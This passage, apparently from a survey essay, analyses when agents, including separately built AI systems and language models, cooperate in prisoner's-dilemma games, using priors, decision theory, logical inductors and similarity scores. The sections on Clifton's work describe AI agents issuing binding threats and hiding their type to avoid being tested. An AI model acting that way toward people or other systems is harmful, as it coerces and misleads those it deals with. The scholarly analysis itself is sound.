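The result depends on which unlikely type the players have in mind. Kreps and colleagues also consider a Bob who might enjoy mutual cooperation more than exploiting a cooperator. In that case, cooperation can last only if Alice and Bob each think the other might be this type. Even then, some equilibria have lasting cooperation and others have none.

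Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed that the choice of unlikely type can support almost any outcome of a long game, however small that type's probability, provided both players get more than they could guarantee themselves. In the standard game, each player can guarantee 1 per round. If the players alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only Alice defects, she averages 4 and Bob averages 1.5. A small credence in a suitable unlikely type could support this outcome, just as it could support full cooperation.

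The theory therefore explains how cooperation could be rational, but we can use it to predict cooperation only if we know which types of opponent people consider possible, though tit-for-tat is a natural candidate. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in the laboratory and found that it seemed to predict behaviour well. But reputation may not be the whole explanation. In a later experiment, players moved in turn, and those who moved first could see how their opponents had behaved in an earlier game. This should have prevented the opponents from building a false reputation, yet cooperation increased. First movers were more trusting when they saw a good record, but no less trusting when they saw a bad one.

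### Not knowing what the other player believes

Alice may also be unsure how much Bob trusts her. *Belief Diversity and Cooperation* (Lukyanov and Li, 2025) studies this in a single round between two strangers. Each may be an honest type, who always cooperates, or a strategic type, who chooses. Mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. A strategic player who defects against a cooperator gets b, minus a moral penalty m if the cooperator is honest. A player who cooperates with a defector loses an amount that only that player knows. In the main example, this amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

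If Alice were sure that Bob would cooperate, she would get 1 by cooperating and b − πm by defecting, where π is her credence that he is honest. She would therefore cooperate when π is at least (b − 1)/m, which is 20 percent if b is 3 and m is 10. Lukyanov and Li compare players who know they have the same credence with players who do not know each other's credence. Solving their equations for these values of b and m gives the following shares of strategic players who cooperate.

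| Credence that the other is honest | Shared and commonly known | Private |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 33 percent | 0 |
| 19 percent | 89 percent | 100 percent |
| 20 percent or more | 100 percent | 100 percent |

Below the threshold, the more Alice expects a strategic Bob to cooperate, the more she is tempted to exploit him. When credences are private, she thinks his could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, so she expects him to cooperate 82 percent of the time if he is strategic. If her own credence is 10 percent, she is strongly tempted to exploit him. She would be less tempted if it were common knowledge that his credence was also 10 percent, because she would then expect him to cooperate only a third of the time. At 19 percent, she would be more tempted if their credences were common knowledge, because she would then expect more cooperation from him than when they are private.

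Lukyanov and Li conclude that private beliefs reduce cooperation when trust is low and increase it when trust is high. In this example, however, private beliefs increase cooperation only when the credence is between about 18 and 20 percent. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because a suspicious player who does not know her partner's credence also assumes that he is probably much more trusting than she is. This assumption causes much of the difference.

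The analysis also covers players who know that their credences differ. If Alice's credence is below the threshold and Bob's is above it, an increase in Bob's trust makes him more willing to cooperate, but it makes Alice less likely to cooperate because she takes advantage of his willingness. Persuading the more trusting player to trust even more can therefore make things worse.

### Learning the opponent's type

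Over several encounters, Alice can revise her probabilities as she watches what others do. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simulated player that does this, the Bayesian Reciprocator. It maximises its own payoff plus the other players' payoffs, each weighted by its credence that that player is also a Bayesian Reciprocator. This credence replaces the fixed fraction α in the earlier calculation and changes with experience.

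Suppose Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who can pay 1 to give Alice 3. He gives if his credence that she is also a Bayesian Reciprocator is above 1/3. The program starts this credence at 1/2, so he gives at first. Suppose he also assigns credence 1/4 to her being an altruist, who values everyone's payoff equally, and 1/4 to her being selfish, and he expects 2.5 percent of choices to be made by mistake. When Alice has her first chance to give, before she has seen him act, his credences change as follows.

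| Alice's type | Before | After she gives | After she keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Reciprocator | 50 percent | 66 percent | 5 percent |
| Altruist | 25 percent | 33 percent | 2 percent |
| Selfish | 25 percent | 1 percent | 93 percent |

If she keeps her money, Bob's credence falls well below 1/3 and he stops giving. If she had first seen him refuse to give, he could conclude less from her refusal, because a Bayesian Reciprocator in her position might have refused in return. So he has to work out what she believes about him to interpret her action. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid an endless chain of beliefs about beliefs by having each pair of players track what an onlooker would conclude from the events both players saw.

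Bayesian Reciprocators competed in a simulated population of ten, in which players tended to copy those who earned more. The number of options and their costs and benefits varied between encounters. Selfish players did best when pairs met fewer than three times, but with three or more encounters, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. With nine encounters, they outcompeted selfish players as long as fewer than about 30 percent of actions were errors. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, they also outcompeted tit-for-tat and several other well-known strategies under most conditions. Cooperation among those simpler strategies broke down once the error rate exceeded 10 percent.

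Errors of perception did much more damage than errors of action. In a version where no pair met twice but everyone watched every encounter, cooperation survived when more than 20 percent of actions were slips, but selfish players took over when observers misperceived 7.5 percent of actions. This is because everyone sees the same slip, while a misperception gives players different evidence and each still assumes that the others saw the same thing.

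These results are good evidence that learning about types can support cooperation, but the tests were favourable in two ways. The program's starting list included every type in the population, and all the Bayesian Reciprocators started from the same prior. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found that the weight the reciprocators gave their own type made little difference, but they did not test reciprocators with different priors against each other.

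Learning an opponent's strategy is harder when the opponent is learning too. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (Patra, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) studies a player who assumes that her opponent's chance of cooperating depends in a fixed way on her last move and the state of a shared resource. She starts with equal credence in every such strategy, and after each round she adopts the one that now seems most likely to be her opponent's. She can eventually identify the strategy of an opponent who fits her assumption. But when two such learners play each other, their beliefs cannot converge, because neither has a fixed strategy to discover.

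A player's starting probabilities can affect her payoffs even after she has identified her opponent. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs*, compared ten methods of setting a prior over ten possible opponents in 78 simple games. The list always included the real opponent, and the player usually identified it within 20 rounds. The choice of prior still often made a significant difference to average payoffs, in some cases over games of 10,000 rounds. Different priors led to different opening moves, and the opponents adapted to those moves. Identifying the opponent by round 20 may therefore be too late to undo an early mistake, as it is with an opponent who never forgives. Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the prior's effect and sometimes increased it.

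### Defectors who exploit a known policy

A policy that suits a population can also attract players who take advantage of it. Suppose everyone decides as Alice does except for a few players who always defect and whom nobody can recognise. Evidential reasoners cooperate as long as they make up more than a third of the population. The table shows each type's average payoff in a single round.

| Share who decide as Alice does | Their payoff | A defector's payoff |
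|---|---|---|
| 99 percent | 2.97 | 4.96 |
| 67 percent | 2.01 | 3.68 |
| 34 percent | 1.02 | 2.36 |

Defectors always do better than cooperators, so anyone who joins this population and knows its policy has a reason to join as a defector. If enough of them do, the share of cooperators falls to one third, where cooperators earn no more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected.

Defenders of cooperation reply that a defector's success does not show that defecting is wise, since a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it would earn just as much. If agents like Alice all defected when they made up 99 percent of the population, they would get 1 each instead of 2.97. This reply works well if the defectors are simply part of the environment, but it is less convincing if someone created them because Alice's policy made it profitable. Sending in a defector is then a commitment, like throwing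 away the steering wheel in Chicken, and choosing a policy without considering its effect on later entrants overlooks one of its disadvantages.

Alice cannot remove the incentive to defect by cooperating less often. If a share p of the population cooperates, a defector still earns 1 + p more than a cooperator. She and others like her could stop cooperating once defectors exceeded some limit, such as 5 percent. That might deter more defectors from joining at the limit, but it would not deter anyone below it, and if it failed, they would have to carry out a punishment that would also hurt them. Recognising defectors would be a better solution, because Alice could then cooperate only with her own kind.

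### When the two sides' priors do not match

The calculation can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it. Bob's best strategy depends on what Alice believes about him, and he may be wrong about that. In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) considers this problem for AI systems that different developers build to act on their behalf. Theorists usually assume that such players have a common prior over each other's private information. Clifton doubts that separately built systems would have one by default, because many different priors are reasonable.

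In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another. Suppose Bob demands a concession that would leave Alice 20 worse off, and threatens to do her 100 worth of damage if she refuses. Carrying out the threat would be the worst outcome for both. Bob may have committed to carrying it out, or he may be bluffing. Assume that a bluffer would make the same threat, so hearing it does not change Alice's credence, r, that Bob has committed. Her expected loss is 100r if she refuses and 20 if she yields, so she yields when r is above 0.2.

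When Bob can commit to a strategy in advance, he will do so only if he expects Alice to yield. The outcome therefore depends on both how likely Alice thinks each kind of opponent is and what Bob guesses about her beliefs.

| Bob's guess | Alice's credence | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | He threatens, she yields and loses 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | He makes no binding threat |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | He makes no binding threat, though she would have yielded |
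| 0.4 | 0.1 | He threatens, she refuses, and he carries out the threat |

Only the last case ends in disaster, although both agents did the best they could given their beliefs. If they shared a prior and both knew it, Bob would never have to carry out a threat, but Alice might still have to pay him.

Clifton suggests several remedies that require different amounts of agreement between the developers. They could build a single agent together, or jointly choose the designs of their separate agents so that both form the same credences from public information. If they won't agree to either, they could agree on a method for setting a common credence in the most dangerous encounters. For example, they could choose a formula that measures how well a credence fits the evidence both sides have seen, and have their agents use the credence that fits best.

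Averaging the agents' reported credences would be less reliable, because an agent might lie. If both really put the probability at 0.3, Alice could report zero and bring the average down to 0.15, which is low enough to justify refusing. One critic thought that developers who could coordinate their agents' priors exactly might as well deploy a single agent. That objection is weaker against a method they would use only in emergencies. But the agents would still need to recognise when to use it, and Clifton leaves open how they should decide.

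A prior is supposed to express what an agent believes, so it may seem odd to choose one by negotiation. Clifton answers that an agent with limited computing power may have no uniquely correct prior, especially if its "beliefs" are a complicated property of a neural network. This answer seems reasonable where the evidence allows several priors, but it gives Alice little reason to adopt a credence that she considers clearly wrong.

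### Why observation may not remove the mismatch

Clifton (2021), in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, explains why agents may fail to correct their priors even after watching each other for a long time. A model is unidentifiable if another model predicts exactly the same observations, so no amount of such data can distinguish them.

The example is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. Suppose Alice has watched Bob reject every offer of 20 percent or less and accept every larger one. He may dislike unfair offers for their own sake, or he may be building a reputation to get better offers later. Clifton describes two models of Bob, and in both, an offer below 40 percent counts as unfair.

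| Model of Bob | Dislike of an unfair offer | Expected future gain from rejecting it | Accepts offers above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly fairness | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Mainly reputation | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Bob accepts an unfair offer only if it is larger than the sum of the two numbers. This sum is the same in both models, so Alice's credences in them don't change however many games she watches.

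The difference matters when Alice makes Bob an offer in a game that both know will not be repeated. Bob has no reputation to build, so he accepts anything above 15 percent if the first model is right and anything above 5 percent if the second is. If Alice offers slightly more than 15 percent, Bob accepts under either model and she keeps almost 85 percent. If she offers slightly more than 5 percent, she keeps almost 95 percent, but only if the second model is right. She therefore makes the lower offer if her credence in the second model is above 85/95, or about 89 percent. If her credence is 90 percent but the first model is right, Bob rejects her offer and both get nothing.

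Alice could tell the models apart if she saw Bob play a game that he knew was his last. But Bob may have a reason to prevent such tests, because if he cares only about his reputation, he benefits when others think he hates unfairness. The ordinary player in Kreps and colleagues' theorem also hides his type when he imitates tit-for-tat. This sustains cooperation in that game, but hiding one's type in a dispute over a threat could lead to disaster. And if targets always yield to threats, nobody finds out which threats were bluffs.

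Clifton proposes giving agents good priors about each other and ensuring they can reason about many models that fit the data equally well. An agent that gave both models of Bob equal credence would offer slightly more than 15 percent, and Bob would accept. This is good advice for a designer who knows which models are plausible. But when the models fit the data equally well, the choice of prior still determines the offer, so two developers who followed the advice independently could still build agents that misjudged each other.

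## When agents disagree about how their decisions are linked

If two models of Bob predict the same moves, Alice may watch him for a long time and still not know which is right. An evidential reasoner also has to judge how Bob's choice is linked to hers, but she only sees what he does alongside the choice she actually makes. If Alice and Bob judge the link differently, one may cooperate while the other defects, even if they agree about everything either could check.

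### Two credences

Let a be Alice's credence that Bob will cooperate if she does, and b her credence that he will cooperate if she defects. With the standard payoffs, cooperating is worth 3a and defecting is worth 5b + 1(1 − b) = 1 + 4b. She therefore cooperates when

3a > 1 + 4b.

For her to cooperate, a must be above 1/3 even if she is sure that Bob will defect whenever she does, and b must be below 1/2 even if she is sure that he will cooperate whenever she does. A causal reasoner never cooperates, because for her a and b are the same number.

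The earlier threshold of 5/7 is the special case in which a = q and b = 1 − q, where q is the chance that Bob's choice matches hers. The online *Appendix* to *Conditions for Superrationality-motivated Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma* instead supposes, like the earlier example of a mixed population, that a Bob who is not linked to Alice acts the same way whatever she does. If e is her credence that the two decisions are completely linked, and g is her credence that an unlinked Bob would cooperate, she should cooperate when

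e > (1 + g)/(3 + g).

The threshold for e is 1/3 if an unlinked Bob would certainly defect and 1/2 if he would certainly cooperate. So Alice needs an estimate of how likely an unlinked Bob is to cooperate, as well as a view about the link. The *Appendix* leaves open how she should make this estimate. She wouldn't need it if the payoff for exploiting a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, because defecting would then gain her 1 whatever an unlinked Bob did, and the threshold would always be 1/3.

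The two doctors are in this simpler position because their doses add up. If each is nearly certain of their own diagnosis, Alice expects 10,000q useful doses from cooperating and 5,000q + 15,000(1 − q) from defecting, so she cooperates when q is above 75 percent. If each has only 80 percent credence in their own diagnosis, the threshold falls to about 64 percent, because Alice gives up fewer expected doses by cooperating, relative to what she gains if Bob cooperates.

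### When only one player believes in the link

Suppose Alice puts the chance of a match at 0.9 and Bob puts it at 0.6.

| | Expects from cooperating | Expects from defecting | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice (q = 0.9) | 2.7 | 1.4 | Cooperates | 0 |
| Bob (q = 0.6) | 1.8 | 2.6 | Defects | 5 |

They would have got 3 each if both had held Alice's credence, and 1 each if both had held Bob's. Alice would therefore have done better by sharing Bob's low credence that their decisions were linked.

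Alice could protect herself by finding out what Bob believes. If she knew that he was an evidential reasoner with a credence of 0.6, she could work out that he would defect whatever she did. Her a and b would both fall to about zero, and she would defect too. She would avoid being exploited, but neither of them would get the 3. Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's only while she is uncertain what he will do, so a player who predicts the other too well loses her evidential reason to cooperate.

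The credences 0.9 and 0.6 cannot both come from one probability distribution over the four possible outcomes. Alice expects a match with probability 0.9 whichever choice she makes, so her overall probability of a match is 0.9, while Bob's is 0.6. *Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn, 2007) rules out such disagreements by definition. In a dependency equilibrium, both players take their conditional credences from the same joint distribution, and every action with positive probability maximizes expected utility given those credences. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria of the prisoner's dilemma.

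But if both players are certain to cooperate, the distribution contains no information about what would happen if one of them defected. Spohn therefore uses distributions in which every outcome is possible, and lets the probability of everything except mutual cooperation shrink towards zero. The result depends on how these probabilities shrink. Suppose the players defect together in 1 percent of cases and otherwise cooperate together, with a negligible chance of any other outcome. Then a is about 1 and b is about 0, so cooperating is better. If instead each player defects in 1 percent of cases independently of the other, a and b are both 0.99, and defecting is worth 4.96 against 2.97 for cooperating. In both examples, the players both cooperate at least 98 percent of the time. Spohn requires only that some suitable sequence of distributions exists, so his result shows that the players could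 consistently hold beliefs that support cooperation, but gives them no reason to prefer those beliefs to ones that support defection.

Spohn had set the idea aside for 24 years because he doubted that it made sense. Neither player's choice causes the other's, and it would be absurd for each to cause the other. He answers that the players' situations may have a common cause, which would make their choices evidence about each other without either causing the other.

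### Predictions that nobody can check

Suppose Alice and Bob are programs that can read each other's code but cannot run it to the end before choosing. Alice might notice that the two programs have a similar structure, or that the same training method produced them, and raise her credence that their outputs will match. Her a and b are then credences about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would be true if a computation had a certain output, even though its actual output may be different. Alice's program has only one output. If it is "cooperate", she will find out whether Bob cooperated, which tests a, but she can never test b because it was mathematically impossible for her program to output "defect".

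Some decision theorists conclude that Alice and Bob could agree on everything that mathematics can prove and still disagree permanently about how their decisions are linked. A calculation would show who was right about a theorem or a digit of pi, but it would not settle this disagreement. Alice and Bob each predict mathematical facts using rules of thumb that have worked before. These rules also lead them to opinions about cases that never arise, and two sets of rules that predict real results equally well can lead to different opinions about those cases.

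Logical inductors, whose credences are market prices that no efficient trader can exploit, show how this could happen. In an example from *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, an agent must take either $5 or $10 and uses market prices to estimate what each choice would bring. One trader, which starts with most of the market's money, bets that taking the $5 will bring $5 and that taking the $10 would bring nothing. The market cancels a conditional bet if its condition is false. The agent takes the $5, so the trader's first bet is accurate and its second is cancelled. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day, so the agent never learns that taking the $10 would have brought $10.

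A commenter pointed out that the agent would avoid this mistake if it assigned probability 1 to everything it had already proved, since it can easily prove what the $10 is worth. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, Alice may be unable to prove what Bob will do. If a rich trader keeps her a at 0.2, she expects 0.6 from cooperating and at least 1 from defecting, so she always defects and the trader never loses a bet. Two logical inductors with unlucky starting distributions of wealth could defect forever, even as their credences about provable mathematics became arbitrarily accurate. This is consistent with the guarantee that Garrabrant and colleagues proved, because traders can't profit from bets that the market always cancels.

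The same thing could happen with a commitment. Suppose Alice and Bob will both defect unless something changes, and Alice is thinking about rewriting her program so that it must cooperate. She applies her rules of thumb to a few patterns in Bob's code and estimates a probability of 0.2 that he would cooperate in return. She decides against the commitment because it is worth 0.6 to her, less than the 1 she gets from mutual defection. Bob has considered the same question and estimates a probability of 0.9 that he would have cooperated, which would have made the commitment worth 2.7 to her, so he is surprised when she does not make it. They both defect and get 1. Neither prediction is tested, because both were about what would happen if she committed. Neither agent has a reason to revise their rules, so they could make the same mistake again.

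Someone with enough computing power could test part of this by running Bob's program on an altered version of Alice's code. The test would show how Bob responds to a different program, but not what follows if Alice's actual program has a different output, which is what an evidential reasoner wants to know when she asks what her choice indicates about Bob's. It would also be about as hard as predicting Bob in the first place.

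The disagreement need not be as bad as these examples suggest. Before Alice chooses, she does not know which case is real, so she uses the same rules for both. Each decision then tests one of the cases, and a rule that does badly in these tests loses influence over the untested cases too. Many such tests have supported the belief that a near-copy of an agent will act as the agent does. One decision theorist who set out the argument for permanent disagreement estimated a 20 percent chance that such disagreement would stop superintelligent agents from coordinating if coordination were their only aim. The worry seems most serious for unusual commitments between agents with little in common, because neither will have seen many similar cases.

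### Attempts to reach agreement

Alice could try to predict Bob using his rules of thumb instead of her own. She might then realise that he would welcome the commitment. But Bob's program is as complicated as hers, and she would still have to use her own rules to work out what he would do if her program had a certain output.

Talking has a similar difficulty. Suppose Alice says that she will cooperate if Bob says "coconut". Bob then knows that her program produces this sentence, but he still has to work out whether saying "coconut" would make her more likely to cooperate than saying "banana", and his rules may give a different answer from hers. People can make such offers because they learn language from each other and have similar brains. Alice and Bob could build the same kind of trust over many small offers, since Bob would see whether she cooperated each time he said the word, but two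 programs that meet only once cannot do this.

A third remedy is random exploration. The agent takes every available action with some small probability, so it eventually collects evidence about all of them. This solves the problem of the $5 and the $10, but *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* explains why it can destroy cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Alice usually cooperates but defects at random in 1 percent of rounds. Bob has about as much computing power as she does and tries to match his choice to hers. He cannot tell in advance which rounds are random, so he cooperates about 99 percent of the time in those rounds too. From her records, Alice estimates that a and b are both about 0.99, so defecting seems to be worth 4.96 and cooperating 2.97. She learns to defect, Bob learns to expect this, and each ends up with about 1.

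Alice's records are accurate, but they show what happens when she defects unpredictably, not what would happen if she were the kind of agent that defects. For the same reason, exploration may not help two players who are already defecting. If Alice occasionally cooperates at random and Bob doesn't predict it, he will defect in those rounds too, and she will conclude that cooperating gains her nothing. Random cooperation can lead to a better outcome only if Bob can foresee it, or see it and respond in later rounds. Exploration also requires an agent to take disastrous actions occasionally.

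*Predictable Exploration* suggests trying out whole policies in a way that the other player can foresee. One such policy is NicerBot, which estimates the probability that the other player will cooperate and cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Suppose Alice copies Bob's probability of cooperating, p, exactly. With the standard payoffs, Bob expects 1 + 3p − p², which rises from 1 if he never cooperates to 3 if he always does, so his best response is to cooperate. The small addition matters when two NicerBots meet, because each keeps raising its probability slightly above the other's until both cooperate fully. *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* also discusses NicerBot, after observing that when researchers moved from proofs to logical inductors, they lost a way for programs to cooperate by proving things about each other.

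For this to work, the exploration has to be predictable to Bob but not to the market that Alice uses to evaluate her options. If that market could predict which policy she would choose, its estimates for the other policies would again go untested. *Predictable Exploration* avoids this problem by using the market at two times. An early version, which cannot yet predict the exploration, chooses a policy, and a later version supplies the estimates the policy needs. But the early version must have run long enough to choose sensibly, and it is not clear how long that is. Updateless agents face the same problem when they decide how much knowledge to set aside.

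Another problem is that some opponents may defect against NicerBot itself. A shrewd opponent who realised that Alice was learning which policies work best could defect to teach her to use a more generous version that was easier to exploit. Simpler agents would defect too if they treated NicerBot's prediction as fixed.

The most thorough remedy is for Alice and Bob to merge their ways of learning. They could pool the traders from both their markets and keep those that have made the most money, or run a single market with all the traders from the start. The single market takes more computation, but it tests every trader against the same competition. In separate markets, a trader can make money in Bob's market only because the other traders there are worse.

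In a simple example, Alice's rule gives a 0.9 chance that two similar programs will make the same choice, and Bob's gives 0.6. Both agents start with equal confidence in the two rules, then test them on ten other pairs of programs they can run.

| Pairs that matched | Weight on Alice's rule | Shared q | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 62 percent | 0.78 | Cooperate |
| 7 of 10 | 21 percent | 0.66 | Defect |

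Either way, Alice is no longer exploited. Whether the merger leads to cooperation depends on the evidence, as it should. But the evidence concerns pairs of programs whose outputs anyone can check, and Alice and Bob have to trust that a rule which does well on those will also do well on the case that never happens. This seems reasonable, since people often rely on similar generalisations. The argument doesn't explain how two agents who have never met would come to merge. Each would first have to predict what the other would do if it agreed, which is the kind of question they disagree about. Merging is therefore more useful to partners who already trust each other and want to judge their link to a third party. They must also avoid learning too much about that third party, because once they know what it will do, their own choice is no longer evidence about it.

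### Near-copies

Even agents with very similar designs can disagree about how their decisions are linked if they differ on what a decision changes. In functional decision theory, an agent chooses as though she were setting the output of her calculation. An exact copy carries out the same calculation, so its choice changes with hers and she cooperates. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that this reasoning fails for any two agents who are likely to meet in practice.

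Real agents can only approximate an ideal decision theory. They use shortcuts and have limited time, so two of them will probably approximate it differently. Alice's calculation is then not strictly the same as Bob's, and setting the output of hers does not change the output of his. She therefore defects, as a causal reasoner would. She might have some credence that the two calculations are identical, but there are so many ways to approximate a theory that this credence would be far too low to make her cooperate.

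Conditional probabilities can favor cooperating even when the calculations are not identical. Suppose Alice and Bob each do what the ideal theory recommends 90 percent of the time, with independent errors, and Alice gives even odds to whether it recommends cooperating. Their choices will match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. This is above 5/7, so she cooperates if she reasons from conditional probabilities. The same holds as long as each of them does what the theory recommends more than about 83 percent of the time.

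The even odds are essential. If Alice already knew what the ideal theory recommended, her choice would tell her nothing more about Bob's, since their errors are independent. Then a would equal b and she would defect. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* acknowledges this condition, and also that the link between the agents' choices may be weak if two developers give their agents slightly different starting principles and the agents then develop separately.

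Defenders of the causal approach could reply that the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is simple enough for both agents to follow the ideal theory exactly, even if they only approximate it elsewhere. The article argues that the agents would then need to draw the line between simple and difficult problems in exactly the same place. That requirement seems too strict, because if both agents do the same short calculation in this game, it is hard to see why their behaviour in other games should matter.

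One commenter thought the argument took its diagrams of logical causes too seriously. On this view, a diagram is a practical model of what happens when an agent decides, and agents who care about different things may draw it differently. Alice could then treat her calculation and Bob's as one and cooperate. The causal approach no longer has to find an exact match, but the original disagreement returns. If Bob draws two separate calculations where Alice draws one, he will defect and exploit her, and they have no agreed way to decide whose diagram is right.

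Each theory is best by its own standard, and there is no neutral way to score them, so the article does not claim that one is correct. It concludes that anyone who wants agents to cooperate reliably with others that are similar but not identical should prefer conditional probabilities. The calculation above supports this, provided that the agents also estimate the probabilities in similar ways.

### Measuring the difference

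Players may not have to judge the link between their decisions themselves if someone else can measure it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, studies a game in which two people each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a number that indicates how different the two policies are. A policy can then cooperate if the number is low and defect if it is high.

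In the main example, each person chooses only a threshold, and their policy cooperates if the number it receives is at or below that threshold. The number is the distance between the two thresholds plus random noise, which is drawn separately for each policy and is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate. If Alice lowers hers to 0.9, the number each policy receives goes up by 0.1. Bob's policy then defects 10 percent of the time, and Alice's defects 20 percent of the time because her threshold is also lower.

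Whether Alice benefits from sometimes defecting depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld and colleagues use a game in which exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 4. Alice gains 1 each time she defects and loses 3 each time Bob does, so her average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9, and full cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. With the standard payoff of 5, her average rises to 3.08, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium under this measure. The most cooperative equilibrium then has both thresholds at 2/3, which means each policy cooperates two-thirds of the time and the average payoff is about 2.56.

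Oesterheld and colleagues proved that any outcome that gives both players at least what they could guarantee themselves is an equilibrium under some measure of difference. The proof uses a measure designed for the purpose, which is 0 if both players submit the prescribed policies and 1 otherwise. Each prescribed policy plays its part in the outcome if the measure is 0 and punishes the other player if it is 1. The result covers every outcome that players could achieve by reading each other's code in full, including those that heavily favor one player.

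A second theorem rules out unequal payoffs under more natural conditions. The measure must treat the players alike and be lowest for exact copies, and large differences must reveal little about the other player's policy. The game must also be symmetric, and each player's action must contribute a fixed amount to each payoff. Under these conditions, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff if no other equilibrium is better for both. The idea of the proof is that a player getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy. The theorem does not apply to the standard game, where defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. It does apply to the doctors if they are equally confident, because their doses add up.

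This approach avoids the puzzle about logical counterfactuals. If Alice submits a different policy, she changes the number that Bob's policy sees, so even a causal reasoner can have a reason to submit a cooperative policy. She can also work out what would happen if she chose another policy by running it with Bob's. But the approach requires both sides to accept the same measure and believe that it is accurate.

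Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. They used a more complicated prisoner's dilemma, in which full cooperation gave each player −1 and mutual defection gave −5. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs that started from random networks, the players generally ended in mutual defection, unsurprisingly, because a policy of cooperating with similar players helps only if the other player already has one. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against random opponents. Of these, 26 reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77. The networks cooperated almost fully after the initial training but less once they began training against each other. Training against random opponents may also prepare a network poorly for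 a skilled opponent that aims to defect.

### Language models and similarity scores

More recently, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested nine language models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They gave each model a score from 0 to 100 percent for its similarity to the other player and let it decide what the score implied. When the instructions did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at a score of 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent and not at all at 100.

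The models' written reasoning helps explain these differences. Some treated the other player as a separate decision-maker whom they could not influence, and defected even at 100 percent. Others treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. For the remaining cases, most of these models assumed the other player would defect whatever they did, but a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. With the standard payoffs, a player who makes the first assumption cooperates when the score is above 1/3, and one who makes the second cooperates only when it is above 5/7. At a score of 60 percent, the first player would therefore cooperate and the second would defect, even though they agreed about the score.

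Kundu and colleagues also propose an equilibrium concept to describe this behaviour. Each player assumes that if she changes her strategy, the other will make the same change with probability s and otherwise carry on as before. Suppose both players are cooperating and Alice considers defecting occasionally. With the standard payoffs, she gains 2 each time she defects and loses 3 each time Bob follows her, so mutual cooperation is stable if s is at least 2/3. If both are defecting, she loses 1 each time she cooperates and gains 4 each time Bob follows, so mutual defection is stable only if s is at most 1/4. When s is between 1/4 and 2/3, both cooperate some of the time.

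The definition lets the players have different estimates of s but requires them to use the same strategy. If Alice's estimate is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.2, she always wants to cooperate more and he always wants to cooperate less, so no equilibrium exists. Kundu and colleagues note that their equilibria do not always exist, and they prove existence only for certain games in which the players agree about how similar they are, so the theory is of little use when players disagree strongly.

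Their other experiments suggest that such disagreements would be common. When models rated their own similarity to another model based on its answers and reasoning, the scores depended more on the model giving the rating than on the model being rated. Models also rated themselves as highly similar to models that had answered a difficult exam very differently. Similarity scores the researchers calculated from that exam led to almost no cooperation, while scores based on questions about morality or personality achieved about 72 percent of the possible gain.

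The models were also poor at telling whether a score was relevant. Kundu and colleagues told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which are unrelated to how anyone will play. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. A player who trusts a meaningless score is in the same position as Alice with her credence of 0.9, and anyone who could fake the score could exploit that player.

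Similar systems may also cooperate for reasons other than seeing their decisions as linked. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that they might find it easier to predict each other, or believe that they want the same things. The written reasoning in Kundu and colleagues' experiments suggests that shared goals are not the main reason, since the models mostly wrote about maximising their own payoff and seldom about the total for both players. Systems that cooperate because they share goals should still do so when they can predict each other perfectly, whereas an evidential reasoner who already knows what the other will do no longer has the link between their decisions as a reason to cooperate.

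## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

If Alice and Bob are programs that read each other's source code before they choose, each may be able to prove what the other will do. They then do not have to agree about how their decisions are linked. A proof can replace a shared prior because anyone who accepts its axioms can check it, whatever credences they started with.

Game theorists model this by adding a stage before the prisoner's dilemma in which Alice and Bob each submit a program. The programs read each other's code, and each then cooperates or defects. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. As with similarity scores, even a causal reasoner may have a reason to submit a program that cooperates.

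### Cooperating only with copies

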